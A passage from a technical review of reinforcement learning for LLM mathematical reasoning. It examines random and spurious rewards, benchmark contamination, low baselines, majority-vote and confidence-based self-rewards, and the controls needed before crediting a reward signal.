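If random updates raise a rare token's probability from 0.02 to above 0.024, the average push is downward, and if they lower it below 0.016, the average push is upward. A common token with a probability of 0.85 also gets an upward push if it drops below 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pushes it back down. Over many batches, common tokens can therefore drift upwards more easily than rare ones. If the model's most common habits tend to produce correct answers, accuracy rises too.

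Only tokens with a probability above about 0.83 cannot reach the upper limit. The model chooses to use code in 65% of responses, but that choice may not depend on a single token that likely. For tokens below that threshold, the argument depends on the band being wider in absolute terms. At a probability of 0.65, the band runs from 0.52 to 0.78, so the probability can change much more than the rare token's can.

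### Conflicting tests of the clipping explanation

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the update, or shrinking the batch. The last two meant that each batch gave only one update. Random rewards then produced no reliable gain. However, the single-update runs made one-eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to improve. When clipping was switched off in the code, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still ended with high accuracy.

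Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model on random rewards with different algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which don't use clipping, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. They also gave GRPO a toy problem with two equally good actions, and it drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO can reinforce what a model already tends to do, although the drop with one seed shows that this doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

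Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. Using the same main training settings as Shao and colleagues, they saw MATH-500 accuracy often improve without clipping and sometimes decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But the unclipped part averages out to zero under random rewards, so a small correction that always points in the same direction could still add up over hundreds of steps. The training runs are therefore stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the size calculation.

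Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before the run became unstable and accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. They argue that a model that is already right most of the time has less to lose from random rewards. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$. For 16 rollouts, that is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. With random rewards, the total is zero on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The argument may explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

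The results vary too much for a few runs to show whether clipping causes the gain. Practitioners can still control for the gain by including a comparison run with random rewards, which will show it whatever its cause.

### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word. One prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

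The table shows the share of problems each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, so the MATH-500 problems were almost certainly in the model's pretraining data. Many studies of RLVR, including several described earlier, rely on Qwen2.5 models and MATH. Their comparisons between two training methods may still be valid, but the size of any gain from training is less trustworthy.

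The leak does not prove that random rewards work by helping the model recall memorized answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which memorized answers could not explain. But when they reworded problems, the model stopped using code. It may have memorized how to solve certain kinds of problems as well as particular answers.

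### Arithmetic that no model has seen

To test rewards without leaked problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and on 700 with ten, and they kept 300 of each for testing.

The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact-match reward would almost never pay out. They instead gave partial credit for a model's answer $a$ when the correct answer is $b$:

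$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,585.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 8,500 earns about 0.50.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format, and the gains faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding the worst answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems, not Qwen's skill at mathematics, explain the earlier success of random rewards.

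The experiment shows that a skilled model can fail to benefit from random rewards. But it changed the kind of problem as well as removing the leak. Long arithmetic leaves little room for a better choice of method, so random rewards might have failed there even if the gains on MATH-500 came from strengthening the model's good habits. The new competition problems in AIME 2025 are a closer comparison. The small changes in scores there fit the leak explanation, but they are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems.

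### Looking for stored answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with incorrect rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. During Qwen's training, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Qwen had become better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions, which would fit a shortcut from a familiar question to its answer.

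Yan and colleagues then labelled a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. Restoring the original weights in the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered it by only 6 points. Accuracy on LiveMathBench questions did not change in either case. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it.

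The labels weaken this conclusion because a question that the model learned to solve by reasoning better would also count as leaked. The untrained model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions labelled as leaked, even though that label is meant for questions it got wrong, so the labels may have depended on how the answers were sampled. The paper also treats Minerva Math as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of that benchmark's problems in the test by Wu and colleagues.

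A later experiment gives a better idea of how much recall might contribute. Yan and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal activity and dampened selected neurons in layer 19 only when the detector flagged a question as leaked. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had started to get right, but none in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the intervention was selective. With the intervention, the model failed 19 of the 128 questions and still solved the other 109. Some of those 109 successes may rely on recall through other parts of the network, and others may come from better formatting or a better choice of method.

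Random rewards can also produce gains without a leak. Yan and colleagues found a small improvement on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest the model had learned to structure its answers better.

### Baselines measured too low

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 is surprisingly low if the model had memorized so much of the benchmark. Much of the low score is due to the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the model before reinforcement learning with five prompts and recorded how often a program could extract an answer.

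| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A detailed prompt from an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless placeholder text in Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Random-reward training brought the model to 70.8%, only two points above its score with the meaningless text and no training. Shao and colleagues do not recommend such prompts, and other random text did not always help. But the table shows that a 20-point gain over the default prompt can occur without any improvement in reasoning.

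Unreadable answers may account for part of the low score. If the unreadable responses had been correct as often as the readable ones, the default prompt would have scored 49.4 / 0.789, or about 63%, close to the 63.2% the model reached after training with the format reward. The match could be a coincidence, because an unreadable response is probably more likely to be wrong. Readability also cannot explain all the differences in the table, since the prompt with the most readable answers did not give the highest accuracy.

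Wu and colleagues found that, before training, the model scored highest without the official chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. A base model has not been instruction-tuned with that template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised the model to the score it already had without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same weakness more widely. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three that used a model's own confidence as the reward. In most of them, the starting scores were well below those in Qwen's own reports or in standardized evaluations. Several trained models scored lower than their starting model did when tested properly. Possible causes of the low starting scores include unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling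 temperature and a short output limit. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the higher baselines were measured with worked examples in the prompt.

They compared published scores and did not retest the trained models. A better test might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount, leaving the gain unchanged, so their audit shows only that the papers had not established their gains. But in the prompt experiments by Shao and colleagues, runs that started from three different prompts ended at similar accuracy, so a better starting prompt shrank the measured gain.

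### Controls to run before crediting a reward

- Train a copy of the model with random rewards and otherwise identical settings, and credit the proposed reward only with its lead over that copy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this would reduce the gold reward's gain from 29.1 points to 7.7.
- Repeat the training on a second model family, such as Llama or OLMo. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, list other surprising claims that need this check, including that one training example can match a whole dataset. Shao and colleagues found that one-example training worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.
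- Test on problems written after the model's training data ends, or on freshly generated ones. If an older benchmark is unavoidable, check first whether the model can complete its problems from partial prompts.
- Tune the untrained model's prompt, temperature and output limit as carefully as the trained model's, and use the same answer extraction for both. Report how many responses had no readable answer.
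- Run several seeds and report each result. Even with a fixed model, one answer per problem on a 30-problem test gives a standard error of about 7 points at 20% accuracy, compared with about 2 points on 500 problems at 70%. Differences between training runs come on top of that.

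## Replacing the reference answer with a majority vote

When a problem has no reference answer, a trainer can treat the model's most common answer as correct. The majority-vote reward is 1 for every rollout that gives this answer and 0 for the others. Self-consistency uses the same vote to choose an answer after training, whereas the majority-vote reward uses it to update the model's weights.

### Training on the test questions

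Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this reward for test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without their reference answers. They repeated four steps for each question:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model and extract the final answers.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
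4. Keep 32 of the 64 responses and use them for a GRPO update.

They held a new vote each time a question came up again, so the labels changed as the model did. They trained separately on each benchmark, with 80 passes through AIME 2024 and 10 through MATH-500. The table shows pass@1 in percent before and after training. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
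|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking mode off) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |
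| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

The last three models' scores on AIME 2024 changed by less than one problem. They almost never solved those problems before training, so there were few correct answers for a vote to select. Gains on GPQA were also small. Voting helps less on multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't give a model scientific knowledge that it lacks.

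Leaked problems and low starting scores may also have inflated the Qwen2.5 gains here. The gains on Llama are better evidence, since random rewards did not help the Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish responses within the 3,072-token limit. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy on the easiest level rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. They attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of knowledge about harder problems. But before training, the model scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the fourth (32.5%). That is hard to explain by mathematical ability, and the token limit may have cut off many of its long responses.

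Still, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the reference answers produced an accuracy curve only slightly higher than TTRL's. Using TTRL to train the same model on one mathematics benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so it was not just memorizing its own answers to the training questions.

### One group of rollouts under both rewards

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a problem whose correct answer is 15. Four rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and two answer 7. Two of the eight are correct, as in the earlier GRPO example, so the gold advantages are the same as there. The majority-vote rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives different advantages:

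| Answer | Rollouts | Gold reward | Gold advantage | Vote reward | Vote advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The vote changes the correct answer's advantage from +1.73 to −1.00. On its own, this update makes 15 less likely and 12 more likely, so the next vote on the same problem will probably favour 12 by a wider margin.

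The two rollouts that answered 7 get a reward of 0 either way. A wrong label still gives the right reward to any wrong answer that differs from it, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's most common answer made up 16.6% of its answers on average, so most wrong answers did not match the label.

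The 92% figure overstates how good the training signal was. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, two of them answer 12, and the other six each give a different answer. Six of the eight rewards from the majority vote are still correct. But the gold reward would produce no update for this group, while the vote gives each rollout that answered 12 an advantage of +1.73. The share of correct rewards therefore does not explain why TTRL works.

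### What more votes can fix

A vote can produce a wrong label because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour another answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses these two errors separately for questions with two possible answers.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions on which the model favours the wrong answer. Assume that the probability of the correct answer is always at least $\gamma$ away from one half. If $U_m$ is the share of wrong labels expected from votes over $m$ samples, then

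$$|U_m - \alpha| \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 0.28 for 16 samples, 0.08 for 32 and 0.006 for 64. More samples soon remove the errors due to chance, but they don't change $\alpha$.

The exponential term is a loose upper bound on the majority vote's error rate. In the earlier example of 25 votes by a model that is right 60% of the time, the bound is 61%, while the actual error rate is about 15%.

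Wang and colleagues also proved that the trained model's expected loss is at most its training loss on the vote labels, plus $\alpha$, plus $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Their proof is for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, so the bound does not apply directly to GRPO. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model trained with 30% wrong labels won't necessarily give wrong answers 30% of the time.

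Strong agreement shows that another vote would probably give the same label, but that label may still be wrong. Estimating $\alpha$ requires outside information, such as reference answers for a sample of the problems. Its value also depends on the problems, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

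### Softer forms of agreement

A majority vote gives the second most common answer the same reward as an answer that appeared only once, and it requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* with Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). EMPO groups responses whose final answers mean the same thing and gives each response a reward equal to the fraction of sampled responses in its group. Text-matching rules group the answers to mathematics questions, and a small language model judges whether answers to other questions are equivalent.

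In the worked example, EMPO gives each 12 a reward of 0.5 and each 15 or 7 a reward of 0.25. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly the same as under the majority vote. The methods differ when the minority answers are not equally common. If the counts were four, three and one, the advantages would be:

| Answer | Rollouts | Majority vote | EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
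| 15 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| 7 | 1 | −1.00 | −2.32 |

EMPO penalizes a close runner-up much less, but it still favours the most common answer. Rewarding larger groups also lowers the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. EMPO leaves out questions with very high entropy, because their most common answer is unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, because more training on them could make the model overconfident.

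Unlike TTRL, EMPO trained on questions separate from the test questions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with reference answers. EMPO's small lead came from AMC, where its 7.5-point advantage amounts to three problems.

Most of EMPO's gain on general questions may have come from learning how to respond. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO with reference answers. But the base model already scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples. Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model caught up with the EMPO and GRPO models in pass@k at large k, much as Yue and colleagues found for RLVR.

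CoVo, short for "Consistency and Volatility", looks at the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, split each response into steps and collected all the final answers that the model had given to the question. After each step, they measured how probable the model found each of these answers, averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens. From this they computed two quantities:

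- Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable one.
- Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer is more probable, as a fraction of the response's length.

A response with ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, has a consistency of 0.7 and a volatility of 0.2 if its final answer leads from step 3 onwards. If its final answer leads only at steps 4 and 9, its consistency is 0.2 and its volatility is 0.8.

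All responses with the same final answer receive the same reward. For $G$ such responses with consistency $C_i$ and volatility $V_i$, it is

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} C_i\,(\cos V_i,\ \sin V_i)\right\|$$

CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning, to keep the responses varied. In the worked example, CoVo would reward the correct answer, 15, more than the majority answer, 12, if responses ending in 15 had a consistency of 0.8 and those ending in 12 had 0.3.

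Volatility has little effect on $r$ in this formula. For a single response, $r$ equals the response's consistency, whatever its volatility. For several responses, $r$ is always between 88% and 100% of their average consistency, because volatility stays below 1.

Consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones on MMLU, another multiple-choice test. These averages do not show how often CoVo favors a correct minority answer over the majority answer, since many of the correct responses would have won the vote anyway. The effect on accuracy was small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo, 67.8% with TTRL, 67.4% with EMPO, and 67.4% with GRPO using reference answers. With only 500 problems, these differences could be due to chance.

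### Why wrong labels do so little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects comparisons from other papers. In these, majority-vote training on separate training problems achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from gold rewards. The analysis of a single prompt does not predict this. For example, Zhang and colleagues proved that enough training with a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

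Training can also improve the majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards and tested it on the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were almost entirely absent from the training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, or about 20%. Repeating the vote without further training corrects only about 7%. The model had never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

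They attribute this to each training step combining gradients from many prompts and applying the total to one set of weights. They tested whether this total points in the same direction under majority-vote and gold rewards. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures this, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular.

Even two gold gradients differ if they come from different prompts, so a direct comparison with 1 would be too strict. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into random halves and calculated three cosines:

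- $X$ compares the vote gradient from one half with the gold gradient from the other.
- $Y$ compares the gold gradients from the two halves.
- $Z$ compares the vote gradients from the two halves.

They then corrected for the noise from having a limited number of prompts:

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

The noise lowers all three cosines, and the division cancels its effect. The result estimates the cosine for an unlimited number of prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is $0.834 / \sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$, or almost exactly 1. They repeated the comparison on four other models, using the same responses for both rewards each time:

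| Model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

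Sampling error can push an estimated cosine above 1, the maximum for a true cosine. For every model, the corrected cosine was equal to 1 within its margin of error.

The comparison left out prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong, because their gold gradient is zero. Including them for Qwen3-4B-Base hardly changed the corrected cosine, which became 0.985. But in the actual batch, the part of the vote update perpendicular to the gold update grew from 43% to 75% of the gold update's length. Problems that the model never solves therefore move it in directions that gold rewards would not.

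A wrong label also has little influence on its own prompt. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 prompts with a wrong majority answer and a usable gold signal. The researchers calculated that the full majority-vote update would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of them. In the worked example, the correct answer's advantage of −1.00 would therefore matter much less than the rest of the batch.

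### How scattered errors cancel and shared errors add up

This argument works only if the errors from different prompts do not all push the same way. Call the contribution of prompt $i$ to the update $v_i$. The squared length of the total is

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

Suppose there are $B$ contributions, each of length 1, and the average dot product between two different ones is $\rho$. The squared length of their sum is $B + B(B-1)\rho$, because expanding it gives $B$ squared lengths and $B(B-1)$ dot products.

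If the contributions point in unrelated directions, $\rho$ is zero and the total has length $\sqrt{B}$, so a hundred contributions add up to a length of only 10. If they share even a slight common direction, the dot products eventually dominate because there are so many of them, and the length then grows in proportion to $B$.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured a $\rho$ of about 0.022 between the gold gradients of prompts with a correct majority. The table uses that value for the whole batch and assumes that 30% of the labels are wrong. Each wrong label adds an error of length 1 at right angles to the gold update. The table shows how far these errors turn the update away from the gold direction.

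| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho = 0.022$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12° | 19° |
| 2,560 | 4° | 17° |

As the batch grows, the angle falls towards zero if the errors are unrelated, but never below about 17° if they are shared. Fewer wrong labels would lower this limit, but only removing the direction the errors share would eliminate it.

The measured errors caused by the majority vote were nearly unrelated to one another. The average cosine between them was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. This makes sense if a mistaken vote for 12 on one problem has little to do with a mistaken vote for 7 on another, while careful working helps with both.

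The vote and gold updates may share some of their direction because both teach the model to format its answers. Both rewards are 0 for a response without a readable answer, so both encourage readable answers on every prompt. In the gold run, the share of readable responses rose from 67% to 84% over the first eight steps. The cosine between the updates does not distinguish improvement in formatting from improvement in mathematics.

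### Random flips and flips by a rule

To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues made some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrong. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. As with random verifier errors, this makes the average update smaller but keeps its direction. Flipping 30% of the rewards leaves 40% of the signal.

In the other version, they flipped about the same share of rewards, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. This encouraged shorter responses on every prompt, whether or not they were correct.

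| Share flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The figure for 30% random flips is too noisy for a reliable interval, but the contrast is clear at 20%, where the update stayed aligned with the gold direction under random flips but lost most of that alignment under the length rule. At 30%, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the gold direction. On the same responses, the majority-vote reward disagreed with the gold reward 7.5% of the time and had a corrected cosine of 0.997.

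The verifier that accepted any response containing "python" made this kind of shared error, and a larger batch would not remove it. A majority vote could have a similar problem on multiple-choice questions if a model tends to choose the same letter when it is unsure.

### Where voting falls behind

The match with gold rewards holds only for a single update from a given set of weights. Wilson and colleagues found it again after 20 steps of majority-vote training, but the two training runs still produced different results. By step 20, accuracy on single answers to MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. The gap was much larger for the accuracy of majority answers over 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. Training on the vote mainly made the model's single answers agree with the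 majority more often, while gold rewards did more to correct the majority answers.

Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap, so errors that cancel within a batch are probably not its cause. Small errors may instead build up over time. The average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. The measurement covered only nine steps, so this may not explain the whole gap.

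The labels also have to come from the current model. At step 20, the untrained model's majority vote was correct on 33% of prompts and the current model's on 35%. But the untrained model's labels produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Voting only once, before training, would save computation but could lose much of the benefit.

The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The comparison of single updates also includes Llama models, but it can't show whether longer training on them would remain stable. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse when a model makes the same systematic error on many problems, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate.

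TTRL repeats a small set of questions many times. In their study of vote labels, Wang and colleagues ran it on five instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks and reported final rather than peak accuracy. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations, fell in four and collapsed in three. On AIME 2025, which is too recent to have leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 6.1% to 17.4%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started below 1%, both collapsed.

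These runs used 240 passes through the 30 AIME problems, in batches of 24. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction of the gold gradients outweighs the differences between prompts only once a batch reaches roughly 40 to 70 prompts, depending on the model. Small batches, repeated questions and weak starting models could all have contributed to the collapses, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

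A team that lacks answers to its target questions may still have answers to similar ones. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) selected about 1,000 problems related to each benchmark from a collection of 265,000 and trained models on them with real verifiers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 23.3% to 41.7%, compared with 38.3% after training on 1,000 problems chosen at random. The gap between related and random problems is only about one AIME question, so most of the gain on AIME did not depend on choosing problems similar to the test questions.

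## Replacing the reference answer with the model's confidence

A majority vote works only if a program can tell when two final answers are the same. Two correct solutions to a coding problem rarely match line for line, and an explanation has no final answer to count. A confidence reward scores each rollout from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it, so a trainer can apply it to any kind of text without comparing answers.

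### Four rewards and what they favour

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys self-generated rewards and lists several measures of confidence. Most of the early work uses the four below, where $\pi_t$ is the model's next-token distribution at position $t$, $\pi_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the token sampled there, and $U$ is the uniform distribution.

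- Self-certainty, $\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t)$, is the reward in a method called Intuitor.
- Negative token entropy, $-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$, is the reward in RENT and in one version of EM-RL, short for entropy minimization by reinforcement learning.
- Sequence log-probability, $\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$, is the reward in another version of EM-RL. Some experiments divide it by the length of the response.
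- Sequence probability, $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$, is the reward in RLSC, short for Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence.

Self-certainty and entropy depend on the whole next-token distribution at each position, while the other two use only the drawn token. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.70, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001. The negative entropy is −0.62 whichever token is drawn, but the log-probability is −0.36 for the first token and −1.21 for the second. (Averaged over all draws, the log-probability is also −0.62.) The entropy reward therefore favours responses that pass through positions where most of the probability is on a few tokens, and the log-probability reward favours responses made of likely tokens.

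Length affects these rewards too. A summed log-probability favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the total. If each token has probability 0.9, the total is −10.5 for 100 tokens and −21.1 for 200. Dividing by length removes this bias, but then padding a response with predictable text can raise its reward. Adding 100 tokens of probability 0.99 to the 100-token response raises its average from −0.105 to −0.058. Self-certainty and negative entropy are also averages, so predictable text can raise them in the same way.

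### How entropy and self-certainty can disagree

Both measures indicate the most confidence when one token has nearly all the probability, but they can rank two less extreme distributions in opposite orders.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.62 | 2.46 |

The model is more confident in the first row by entropy, since one token has almost all the probability, but more confident in the second by self-certainty, even though two tokens there are about equally likely. Self-certainty gives all four tokens equal weight, so the unlikely ones count heavily. A token with probability 0.01 adds 0.80 to the total and one with probability 0.001 adds 1.38, so the two near-impossible tokens in the second row add more than the three unlikely tokens in the first. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands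 of tokens, nearly all of them unlikely at any given position, so self-certainty mostly measures how low their probabilities are.

The two measures can still push a model the same way. Starting from the second row, a small adjustment that directly raises self-certainty moves probability from the second token to the first, and one that directly lowers entropy moves a similar amount. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that rewarding self-certainty, negative entropy or length-normalized log-probability lowers the policy's entropy. Their proofs for self-certainty and log-probability assume that the probabilities in each context can be adjusted separately, which is not true in a neural network. The proof for self-certainty also differentiates the reward itself.

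GRPO does not take the gradient of the reward. Every rollout for a prompt starts from the same first-token distribution, so confidence at that position is identical across rollouts and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. A token gets a higher advantage only if it leads to later positions where the model is more confident. GRPO therefore selects among token sequences, while directly optimizing the reward also sharpens the next-token distribution at each position.

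### Intuitor

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward in an otherwise ordinary GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 128 problems per update, seven rollouts per problem and a KL penalty. The table compares the results, in percentages, with those of GRPO runs that used reference answers or majority votes instead. CRUXEval measures how well a model predicts the output of a short program.

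| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
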